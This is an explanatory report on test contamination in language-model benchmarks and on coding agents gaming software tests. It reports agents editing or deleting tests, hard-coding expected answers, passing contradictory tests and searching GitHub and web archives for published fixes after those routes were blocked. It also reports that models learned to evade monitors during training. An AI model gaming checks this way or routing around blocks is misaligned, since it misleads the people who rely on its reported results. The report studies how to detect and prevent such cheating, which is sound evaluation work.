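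Mild contamination affected the recall questions much less, changing only 2.9% of their results, and some of those changes may be due to the effect of any extra training. But their fidelity of 0.655 is not far above the 0.55 that a model scoring 65% on both versions would get by chance alone.

Low fidelity can result from an unstable model as well as from a badly altered question. Shuffling the answer options doesn't make a chemistry question harder for a person who knows the chemistry, yet it changed the clean models' results on nearly a fifth of questions, apparently because the position of an option influenced their choice. An evaluator can't tell from fidelity alone whether the model or the alteration is responsible, and would need to try the variants on people or on steadier models as well.

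Some of the altered questions were bad. One TruthfulQA question was "At what age can you vote?" MPA added a few sentences about democratic principles and changed the question to ask for the minimum voting age in the United States. The original answer was no longer correct, so a model that answered the new question correctly would be marked wrong. GPT-4o also turned a question about everyday morality into one about the definition of moral wrongness and supplied an answer that a human expert rejected.

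### Resistance in a test that is too hard

An alteration can also get a high resistance score by making a question useless. Suppose a rewrite turns a school chemistry question into one that only a specialist could answer. The clean model fails it, and so does the contaminated model, because remembering the answer to the school question doesn't help. The results agree, so resistance is perfect, but the new question no longer tests whether either model knows school chemistry.

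Resistance is also high when the variants are very easy. If a clean model gets 95% of them right, it has little room to improve, so resistance will be at least 0.95 unless the extra training makes it get some of those wrong. A test will therefore be very resistant if a language model writes its answer options and puts an obviously correct one beside three implausible ones.

Some of Sun and colleagues' variants were harder than the original questions. One ARC question asks for the products of a reaction between hydrochloric acid and sodium hydroxide. The variant meant to test analysis asks how they compare with the products of other acid-base reactions. The researchers say this dramatically increased the problem's complexity, yet analysis questions had a resistance of 0.976 on ARC under mild contamination.

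Fidelity limits how much the average difficulty can have changed, but it doesn't show whether the variants are harder or easier. The clean model's accuracy can't change by more than the share of questions on which its results changed. For MMLU's recall questions, that share was 34.5%, so the variants could have been up to 34.5 points harder or easier on average, or equally difficult. Evaluators should therefore report the clean model's accuracy on the variants alongside the two measures. If that accuracy is very high or very low, high resistance is poor evidence that the alteration works.

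### How the leaked wording matters

Mehrbakhsh and colleagues used addition problems to show that even a rewording that keeps a question's meaning can hide a leak or suggest one where there is none. They trained Llama 2 on 70% of the number pairs, using only one of seven wordings for each pair, and kept the other 30% for comparison.

In a second experiment, the researchers trained the model on either the easiest wording or the hardest. The model trained on the easiest wording did better on most of the other wordings than the model trained on the hardest. The effect of a leak therefore depends on both how the leaked question was worded and how the evaluator rewords it.

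The experiment used one small model, which could partly learn addition from the training sums. If it scored better on a leaked sum in a new wording, it might have remembered the answer, improved at adding, or both. Practice should also raise its scores on unseen sums, so comparing the two sets helps to separate these explanations, but only if both use the same wording.

### Test questions planted early in training

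Sun and colleagues contaminated models that had already been trained. Accidental leaks usually happen during training, when a few test questions appear among an enormous number of web pages. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) studied this case by training models from scratch. The models had 1 billion or 8 billion parameters and were trained on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens (words or parts of words).

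For each model, the researchers trained a twin on the same text with test questions and other material added. They chose at random which questions to insert and how often, from 0 to 256 times. Before training, they removed documents that already contained the inserted material. The insertions made up only 0.08% of the smaller body of text, so each model and its twin trained on almost the same text.

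In models trained on 100 billion tokens, one copy of the test questions was enough to raise accuracy on three of the tests. But the models generally got no better at other questions from the same tests. They improved slightly on the other questions in PopQA, which asks for facts, and in some settings on those in HellaSwag, but they got worse on those in WinoGrande.

WinoGrande shows most clearly how narrow this memory can be. Each item has a blank that one of two nouns can fill, and many items have a near-identical twin with the opposite answer. An invented pair would be:

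*The piano would not go through the door because the ___ was too wide.*

*The piano would not go through the door because the ___ was too narrow.*

The answers are "piano" and "door". Models trained on one sentence of a pair did worse on the other sentence than on sentences from pairs absent from their training data. They probably matched the new sentence to the one they had memorised and repeated its noun, despite the changed word.

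Changing the format could have a similar effect. Wei and colleagues added some WinoGrande items to the models' training data as multiple-choice questions, then tested the models on the same items as fill-in-the-blank questions. The more multiple-choice copies a model had seen, the worse it did on the fill-in-the-blank version.

These results complicate the estimate of inflation, because the usual calculation assumes that a contaminated model does as well on the variants as it would have done without the leak. Suppose a clean model scores 60% on both versions of a test. A leak raises its score on the original questions to 90% but lowers its score on near-identical variants to 50%. The gap is 40 points, although the original score is inflated by only 30. Because the two versions are equally hard for the clean model, an evaluator using the usual calculation would count the whole gap as inflation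 and overestimate it by a third. Treating 50% as the model's true score would also underestimate its skill.

The findings also seem to contradict those of Opoku and Banahene, whose deliberate leak raised accuracy on reworded questions by 19 points. The results likely differ because Opoku and Banahene concentrated the leak in a short burst of training, while Wei and colleagues scattered theirs through billions of other words. A reworded question also keeps its original answer, whereas the answer changes in a WinoGrande twin.

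The timing of a leak also affects how much a model remembers. When Wei and colleagues inserted material only in the first quarter of training, the 1-billion-parameter models had forgotten it by the end. When they inserted it only in the last quarter, the models remembered more than when it was spread throughout. Models trained on more text remembered less, while larger models memorised material from fewer copies. Sun and colleagues trained their models on the test at the very end, so their results apply more to developers who cheat or make a mistake late in training than to those who fail to remove an old web page.

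### Training on reworded questions

In the examples so far, the models trained on the original questions and the evaluator reworded them. A developer can reverse this by training on reworded questions and reporting the score on the originals. Mehrbakhsh and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Yang and others, which showed that training on rephrased or translated test items can improve a model's score and that searching the training text for matching strings did not reliably catch such items.

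Evidence on how well training on paraphrases works is mixed. Wei and colleagues trained models on several paraphrases of MMLU questions, and those models failed to answer the originals. But paraphrases worked well for short biographies generated from templates. At high levels of repetition, the larger model could often supply a detail about a person from the name alone, and it did this better after training on varied paraphrases than on exact copies. Varied wording can therefore teach a model a fact in a form that doesn't depend on any one sentence, and rewording a test will not expose that kind of memory.

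One case became public in July 2026 and involved Soofi S, an open model for German and English that a group of German research institutes and companies had built with government funding. In *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English*, Droste, Fitzek and colleagues (2026) confirm that the model's training text included paraphrased evaluation questions from GPQA. The model had scored 43.4% on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 of the hardest GPQA questions.

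The developers had meant to use paraphrases of questions that benchmark publishers provide for training. They collected these from 25 benchmarks, in English and German, and added them to the annealing phase, a late stage of training in which developers lower the learning rate and use their best data. The collection made up only about 0.05% of the text for that phase, and four of its parts were contaminated.

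The software had selected questions by the name of the section they were published in, which fails if a publisher puts evaluation questions under a name that normally means training material. The developers now check each source against a list based on the benchmark's original publication. They have also released a corrected collection, left GPQA out of the model's average scores and withdrawn the results for another group of benchmarks.

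They report that the GPQA Diamond score rose from 32.3% to 43.4%, but not how much of the rise was due to the leak. The test has 198 questions, so the rise amounts to 22 more correct answers. If the two scores came from unrelated sets of questions, the 95% interval for the rise would be about 2 to 21 percentage points. The questions were the same, so the real uncertainty is probably smaller, but chance could still account for part of the rise.

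Another part could be real learning, since the annealing phase was full of reasoning and science material, and Droste and colleagues had credited that phase with much of the model's improvement in science. Their other results allow a rough check, because Soofi S has the same design as Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano and differs mainly in its training text.

| Test | Soofi S | Nemotron 3 Nano | Difference |
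|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 43.4 | 33.8 | +9.6 |
| GPQA Diamond in German | 41.9 | 37.4 | +4.5 |
| AGIEval (exam questions) | 66.9 | 65.1 | +1.8 |
| ARC-Challenge | 90.6 | 89.4 | +1.2 |
| BBH (reasoning) | 78.8 | 77.8 | +1.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder academic questions) | 51.4 | 51.6 | −0.2 |
| Minerva 500 (competition mathematics) | 79.4 | 64.0 | +15.4 |

Soofi S had a large lead on GPQA Diamond but almost none on the other tests of science and general reasoning, as one would expect if the leak had raised its GPQA score. However, its lead in competition mathematics was even larger, so its training text could evidently produce big improvements on some tests and not others. The comparison makes it plausible that the leak substantially inflated the GPQA score, but it doesn't show by how much.

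Rewording the 198 questions again would not reliably reveal the leak. The model's score never depended on the published wording, so it might do just as well on a new paraphrase, and an evaluator would wrongly conclude that nothing had leaked. New questions of matched difficulty would be a better test. Writing 198 of them would cost about $53,000 at the original rate per question, and the evaluator would still need reference models to check that they were no harder than the originals.

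The most direct method would be for the developers to repeat the annealing phase without the four contaminated parts and compare the two models. Wei and colleagues included such an uncontaminated model in their experiment. Repeating the phase would be expensive, since it accounts for about a quarter of the model's training. The phase also came near the end of training, and the experiments on timing suggest that a model is most likely to retain data from that stage.

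### Marking the questions before release

Droste and colleagues will also search their training text for runs of words that match their evaluation questions. The search should catch exact copies, but it may well miss paraphrases like the ones that caused the problem, so their other safeguard, checking where each question came from, is more important.

Mehrbakhsh and colleagues describe a slower search that can find more of the test questions in the training text. A program finds the passages closest in meaning to each test question, and a strong language model then judges whether any of them is the same question in other words. But this requires access to the training text, which most companies keep secret.

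Outsiders can look for signs of memorisation in the model itself, as Sun and colleagues did when choosing their models. These signs are faint when a model has seen a question only a few times. In Wei and colleagues' largest contaminated model, inserted passages became easier to tell from unseen ones as the number of copies rose. This is a problem for evaluators, because a single copy was enough to raise the score in some of the other models.

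A benchmark's publisher can make it easier to detect training on the test questions by watermarking them before release. In one common kind of watermark, a secret key divides the vocabulary into two halves at each point in a sentence, based on the preceding words. A language model rewrites each question, favouring words from the first half wherever the meaning allows. Readers don't notice the watermark, but a model trained on the questions may become slightly more likely to make the same word choices.

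To check a suspect model, the publisher counts how many of the words the model predicts after phrases in the test belong to the favoured half. A clean model should choose these words about half the time, or about 5,000 times in 10,000 predictions from different phrases. If the predictions were independent, the standard deviation would be 50, so a count of 5,200 would be four standard deviations too high, which happens by chance about 3 times in 100,000. The publisher doesn't need a reference group, because the key determines how often a clean model should choose favoured words.

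Rewording a test before release also avoids the problem of fidelity, because the new wording has no earlier scores to match. Someone still has to check that each rewritten question has the right answer. But a watermark can't help with benchmarks already public, and it can show that a model trained on the questions but not how much this raised its score. It would probably have missed the Soofi leak, because paraphrasing a question replaces many of the word choices that carry the watermark.

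## Coding agents and altered software tests

A coding agent is a language model that can open files, edit them and run commands to complete a programming task. Evaluators can't read every program it writes, so they grade its work with software tests. Each test runs the agent's code on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one.

SWE-bench, a benchmark from 2023, applies this to real projects. Each task comes from a problem that was reported and later fixed in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The agent gets the report and the project's code from before the fix. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that the grader runs two groups of tests, which the agent never sees. One group fails on the old code and should pass once the problem is fixed. The other passes on the old code and should still pass afterwards,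 to check that the agent hasn't broken anything else.

A program can pass the tests without solving the task. Suppose the task is to write a function that recognises prime numbers, and the tests check 2, 7, 9 and 15. A program that stores those four answers passes. So does a genuine attempt that doesn't check whether larger numbers are divisible by 7, and therefore labels 49 as prime. The tests can also fail a correct program, for example if they call the function by a name the task didn't mention.

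*Coding or Cheating?* (2026) lists several ways agents cheat, such as tampering with the tests and writing special cases for the tested inputs. An agent may also find the published fix and copy it. Cheating matters more when developers use the tests in reinforcement learning, because a cheat that passes earns the same reward as a real solution.

### Keeping some tests back

In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) gave agents 154 hard programming problems and let them read and edit the tests. For each problem, they withheld a random 30% of the test cases, up to ten, without telling the agents. They treated a program as suspicious if it passed every visible test but failed a hidden one. Because the split is random, as with Kaggle's public and private scores, the hidden cases should be no harder than the visible ones.

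They used two other detectors. One checked whether the agent had changed or deleted the test files. The other was a language model that read the finished program and judged whether it was an honest attempt. A person then reviewed the flagged cases.

The table combines the results for three commercial agents (OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and Google's Gemini CLI) on the 145 problems with sound tests. The counts are calculated from the published percentages.

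| Reviewed solution | Passed all tests | Passed only the visible tests | Failed a visible test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest attempt | 258 | 4 | 132 |
| Cheating | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Shortcut that solves only part of the problem | 3 | 3 | 25 |
| Correct solution, but the agent deleted the test files | 5 | 0 | 0 |

The hidden tests flagged nine solutions, of which two were cheats, three were shortcuts and four were honest programs that each failed a single hidden test. They missed three of the five cheats, but none of those three had gained a false pass, because two had failed the visible tests and in the third Gemini had altered the test script although its program was correct. The hidden tests were therefore better at correcting the score than at finding agents that cheat. They still let through three other shortcuts, because the test cases for those problems were too alike.

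The language-model judges looked more accurate. On the problems with sound tests, GPT-5 wrongly flagged one honest solution and missed no cheats, and two older models made no mistakes. But the whole comparison included only about a dozen cheats, and people mostly reviewed solutions that some detector had already flagged, so a cheat that every detector missed would probably not have counted against any of them. The check on test files was the least useful, since it mostly flagged Gemini for deleting the test script after its program had passed. Gabor and colleagues think Gemini had learned to clean up files when it finished.

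Agents cheated much more often on the remaining nine problems, whose tests rejected some valid answers. Codex stored expected answers on four of the nine, compared with one of the other 145. Claude Code did so on three of the nine and three of the 145. Nine problems are too few to give a precise rate, but a difference this large suggests that faulty tests can lead agents to cheat, as well as fail to detect cheating.

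### Tests that no honest program should pass

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) used a language model to alter software tests so that they contradicted the task description. In a one-off change, the model altered the expected result of a single test, which might then require the code to report that 7 is not a prime number. In a conflicting change, the model kept the original test and added a copy with a different expected result, so that the two tests also contradicted each other.

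The researchers told agents to follow the description, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if they found a flawed test. An honest agent should therefore score zero, so the evaluator needs no reference group.

That depends on the altered tests being impossible to pass honestly. Zhong and colleagues altered tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 SWE-bench tasks that engineers had checked, and discarded any altered version that the original human fix or the unchanged code could pass. This left 349 tasks. They also altered 103 problems from LiveCodeBench, the collection of shorter problems that *EvilGenie* uses, but had no standard solutions to check the altered tests against.

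GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks, Claude Sonnet 3.7 passed 70%, Claude Opus 4.1 passed 54% and Claude Sonnet 4 passed 48%. GPT-5 passed 54% of the conflicting tasks, Opus 4.1 passed about 50% and OpenAI's o3 passed 49%. GPT-4.1, a weaker model, passed only 13 times in about 700 attempts. Models cheated much less on short problems, and GPT-5 passed only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. All these models date from 2025, so the rates don't describe current agents.

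The wording of the instructions greatly affected the results on the short problems. With the loosest instructions, which told agents to follow the description and pass all the tests, GPT-5 passed 92% of the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks. Those instructions were contradictory, but GPT-5's rate stayed above 85% when the researchers removed the demand to pass the tests. With the strictest instructions, which told agents to stop if a test was wrong, its rate fell to 1%. The rate for o3 fell from more than 85% to 33%. The changes in wording did not significantly affect the models' scores on the original problems.

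Instructions had less effect in large projects. GPT-5's 54% rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks was with strict instructions, and looser ones raised it only to 66%. Letting agents end the task by asking for a human helped much more. GPT-5's rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, though Opus 4.1's changed much less.

Hiding the tests reduced the cheating rate to nearly zero, but agents also solved fewer of the original tasks because they could no longer check their work. Letting agents read the tests but not edit them restored their performance on the original tasks. This restriction worked best against models like Opus 4.1, which cheated mainly by editing tests, but it couldn't stop agents from writing code that special-cased the tests.

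Zhong and colleagues treat every pass as cheating, which is a little too strong, particularly for one-off changes. Programmers often treat a test as a more exact statement of what the customer wants than the description, so an agent might follow a single odd test in good faith, even when told to put the description first. Zhong and colleagues say it is unclear whether one agent, which justified its change as keeping old settings working, had misunderstood the task. Passing two conflicting tests is better evidence of cheating, because a consistent program usually can't satisfy both.

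Even some of the conflicting tests may be passable without cheating. In one published example, a test requires an error message to mention one name, and the added test requires it to mention another. A single message could mention both, which would depart from the task description, but few people would call it cheating. The check against the human fix shows only that this fix fails, and another reasonable fix might pass.

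An evaluator also can't use these rates to work out how many passes on the ordinary benchmark are false, because the rates measure what agents do when a task has no honest solution. An agent that cheats on 76% of impossible tasks might solve nearly all the possible ones honestly.

The altered tasks provided many cheats for testing language-model judges, while *EvilGenie* had provided few. Judges caught 86% to 89% of the cheats on short problems but only 42% to 65% in SWE-bench projects, where agents made changes across several files and often gave plausible reasons for them.

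### Giving the grader wrong answers

An evaluator can also test the grader without an agent, by giving it answers known to be wrong. Rajan (2026) did this in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* for 40 science tasks, in which the grader marks results such as fitted measurements or reconstructed maps. He spoiled each task's correct output in simple ways, such as scaling the numbers, adding noise, shuffling rows or cutting off the end, to produce 780 altered outputs.

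Thirty-five of the graders accepted nothing that was clearly wrong. Four accepted outputs whose errors exceeded the precision the task asked for. The remaining one checked only the number of rows and the smallest value in each table, so it gave full marks to tables that were missing the key locations. Rajan fixed four of the five faulty graders. The one left unfixed accepted a map whose values were all 1.34 times too large, and someone who knows the field has to decide how much error is reasonable there.

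Rajan had also told an agent to look for ways to score on these tasks without doing them properly. The agent scored zero on all 61 tasks it finished, including four of the five with faulty graders. A failed attack is therefore weak evidence that a grader is sound. Spoiled outputs are also limited, since they reveal only the kinds of error that the evaluator thought of.

Wrong code is harder to produce mechanically, so Rajan asked a language model to write false fixes that would pass the tests for 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks. He then compared how each passing fix and the real fix behaved on extra inputs. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a passing fix that behaved differently from the real one for 22.4% of the tasks, and the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so for 57.8%. The result depends on which model writes the false fixes, so an audit doesn't give a fixed measure of how bad a grader is.

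A fix can differ from the real one and still be correct. Counting only differences on cases described in the original report lowers the rate for Sonnet 5.5 to 21.8%. Sonnet 5.5 had also seen part of the real fix, with a warning not to copy it. Without that help, its rate was 32.0%, and 31% of the passing "exploits" it wrote were the correct fix, so solving the problem was sometimes the shortest way to pass the tests.

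Repairing the graders was harder than finding their faults. Rajan had a language model write new tests to block the false fixes. Of the 105 new tests that gave a clear result, 65 rejected the correct fix, usually because of ordinary bugs in the tests. In one run, a language-model judge classified seven of eight faulty tasks as repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one. Rajan now keeps a new test only if the correct fix passes it and the false one fails.

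False fixes also end up in training data. Rajan examined a public collection of 5,016 agent solutions that developers had kept because they passed the tests, and had then used to train a coding model. He compared 873 of them with the real fixes, and 19.4% behaved differently on a case that the task described. A language model judged 6.9% to be wrong fixes and the rest of the differences to be harmless or unclear. Other language-model reviews gave figures between 6.4% and 10.5%. No person checked these verdicts.

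### Solutions left within reach

Cheating can go unnoticed during training until a score looks too good. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* (Adams, Patankar and Martin, 2026) describes a case from the AI company Poolside's training of its Laguna M.1 model. Over one weekend, a training run's score on SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark built from real projects, rose by 20% (apparently percentage points) to about 64%. That would have put the model first on the public leaderboard, ahead of much larger ones. Its scores on other benchmarks had not jumped, so the team suspected cheating.

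The agent could look up the fix because the files supplied with each task included later versions of the project. The team removed those versions, then found agents searching for the fix on GitHub, which hosts most such projects. When the team blocked GitHub, agents tried web archives and other sites. Many of these searches failed, and some may have begun before the later versions were removed, when an easier method was available. Adams and colleagues found similar behaviour in other companies' agents.

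Cutting off the internet would stop the searches, but it would also change what the test measures. Many tasks need downloads, and looking things up is part of a programmer's job. In one case, an agent found a published program that solved a similar but not identical problem, and Adams and colleagues don't think that can simply be dismissed as cheating. They also told agents explicitly not to use existing solutions. This reduced the cheating but didn't end it, and they don't report by how much.

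Naman Jain of Cursor, a company that makes a coding assistant, measured how much such leaks raise scores. An automated audit found that Claude Opus 4.8 had retrieved the published fix in 63% of its successful SWE-bench Pro solutions. Its score fell from 87.1% to 73.0% when the project history was sealed and internet access was restricted, and the score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%.

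Cheating inflated the score by much less than the share of successes that involved it. If Opus retrieved the fixes for 63% of its successes, those tasks contributed about 55 points of its 87-point score. Yet it lost only 14 points when the fixes were out of reach, so it could apparently solve about three-quarters of those tasks without looking up the answer. The true share may be higher, because losing the internet probably also prevented some honest solutions. It may be lower if Opus remembered some of the fixes from training.

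The same can happen on tests unrelated to coding. In March 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had recognised a public test and obtained the answers, according to the technology news site The Decoder. Anthropic later flagged 11 solutions that a group of agents had reached in unintended ways on that test. After a rerun with the leaks removed, 8 of the 11 were still correct, and the score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%.

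### Whether a repair ends the cheating

Poolside's experience suggests that when developers block one method, agents turn to another. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports an audit in which agents still fetched the project or the published fix from GitHub in 24 of 66 sessions, after the developers had removed the later project history from a group of training tasks. The developers then restricted which sites and pages an agent could reach in each task. They had found some form of the correct solution leaking in 60 training environments, and in some cases the feedback on a failed attempt had named the hidden tests.

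Checks for known cheating methods can give false reassurance because they can miss other methods. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes how developers at Xiaomi counted commands associated with looking up later fixes while they trained a model in uncleaned environments. After cleaning the environments, they repeatedly checked their own model and reported no cheating. Several months later, the developers of its successor, *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), ran an adversarial search for weaknesses and found many methods that they had not seen during training and that their cleaning did not cover. The environments may have changed in between, so this doesn't disprove the earlier report.

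Repairing a test stops one cheat from earning a reward, but training can still strengthen any other cheat that passes, just as agents in CoinRun kept running right while that still worked. A judge that withholds the reward for cheating has the same weakness, because any cheat it fails to recognise still earns the reward. Rajan cites two studies in which models learned to evade monitors during training, so training can make cheating subtler as well as change its method.

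The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an attempt to anticipate these problems. Reflection, the company that built Beam, trained it on nearly a million tasks that it had selected from several million. For software tasks, the company took these precautions:

| Stage | Precaution |
|---|---|
| Before training | Remove later project history and leftover copies of the solution |
| Before training | Check that the tests fail on the old code and pass on the correct fix |
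| Before training | Have one judge look for valid solutions that the tests reject, and another for wrong solutions that they accept |
| During training | Mark the agent's code in a separate environment, so that changes to its own workspace can't affect the grader |
| During training | Have a judge examine passing solutions and give successful cheats no reward |
| Between training runs | Remove tasks on which agents have found a new way to cheat |

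Poolside discovered its leak because a score jumped, whereas Reflection also looked for leaks in advance and kept checking solutions that passed. Reflection's precautions address both kinds of marking error, but its account doesn't give the rate of cheating before and after them, so it isn't clear which ones worked. Removing a task stops it from rewarding the same cheat again, but doesn't undo what an agent has already learned. *Maco-RL* (2026) describes similar repairs after agents copied existing solutions in both training and evaluation. Its developers also restored the original test files before marking.

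None of these repairs was a controlled experiment. To test whether fixing a grader during training ends cheating, developers could copy a partly trained model, then continue training one copy with the faulty grader and the other with the repaired one. They could then give both copies new tasks with different weaknesses. If the copy trained with the repaired grader cheated as often as the other, the repair would have removed only one method of cheating. Impossible tasks would be useful for this test, provided neither copy had trained on them.

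The damage from faulty graders may also vary a lot. Rajan cites a preregistered experiment on short programming problems, in which training with leaky tests changed the score on held-out problems by only 0.20 points. That result may not apply to long tasks in large projects, where agents have many more ways to cheat.

### Tests that reject correct solutions

OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified, a test it had helped create in 2024 by having engineers remove faulty tasks, and found both ways to cheat and flaws that would make it a bad measure even without cheating. The best published score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were causing the slow progress.

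OpenAI selected 138 of the 500 tasks, all of which its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138. In 35.5%, the tests were too narrow and rejected correct solutions that lacked particular details of the code. One test required a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked for features that the description had left out. The remaining faulty tasks had miscellaneous problems.

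These percentages don't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI audited tasks that a model had often failed. The faults affected about 82 tasks, or 16% of the 500. If honest agents could solve none of those, they could score at most about 84%. The best score was already close to that, so further gains would be hard to interpret.

OpenAI also looked for contamination. It gave GPT-5 the description and correct fix for each task, then had it try to get details of them out of three other models in up to 15 turns. Another language model checked the strongest cases to make sure GPT-5 had not given too much away. All three models could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for at least some tasks. The examples are convincing, but OpenAI doesn't say how many tasks each model had memorised or how much this raised its score.

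The two problems make each other worse. An agent that has never seen the project has little chance of guessing an unstated function name, but one that remembers the published fix can supply it. OpenAI noticed this when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In its written reasoning on one of them, the model mentioned that a later version of the software had introduced the unstated setting that the tests required. Such tasks happen to work rather like the ones in *ImpossibleBench*, since a pass suggests prior knowledge. However, including them in the leaderboard raises the scores of contaminated models and penalises honest solutions.

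Renaming things would not settle how much of the score comes from memory, since a model can still recall a memorised answer after the wording changes. In *Reveree*, Benkraouda, Cai and colleagues (2026) renamed or paraphrased security puzzles in which an agent analyses a program to find a hidden string. Agents still solved most of the puzzles they had solved before. On one of the two puzzle collections, models could produce some of the strings from the descriptions alone. The researchers conclude that the agents combine real analysis with memory.

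OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, where it had found fewer and milder signs of contamination. But Poolside's agents had found the fixes in SWE-bench Pro's task files, and in a later audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken. Rajan reports that engineers then spent 404 hours on a second version, repairing or retiring 480 of the 731 tasks. His attacker could still pass 23 of 100 sampled tasks with a wrong fix, and he could not determine whether its passing fixes for another 35 were right.
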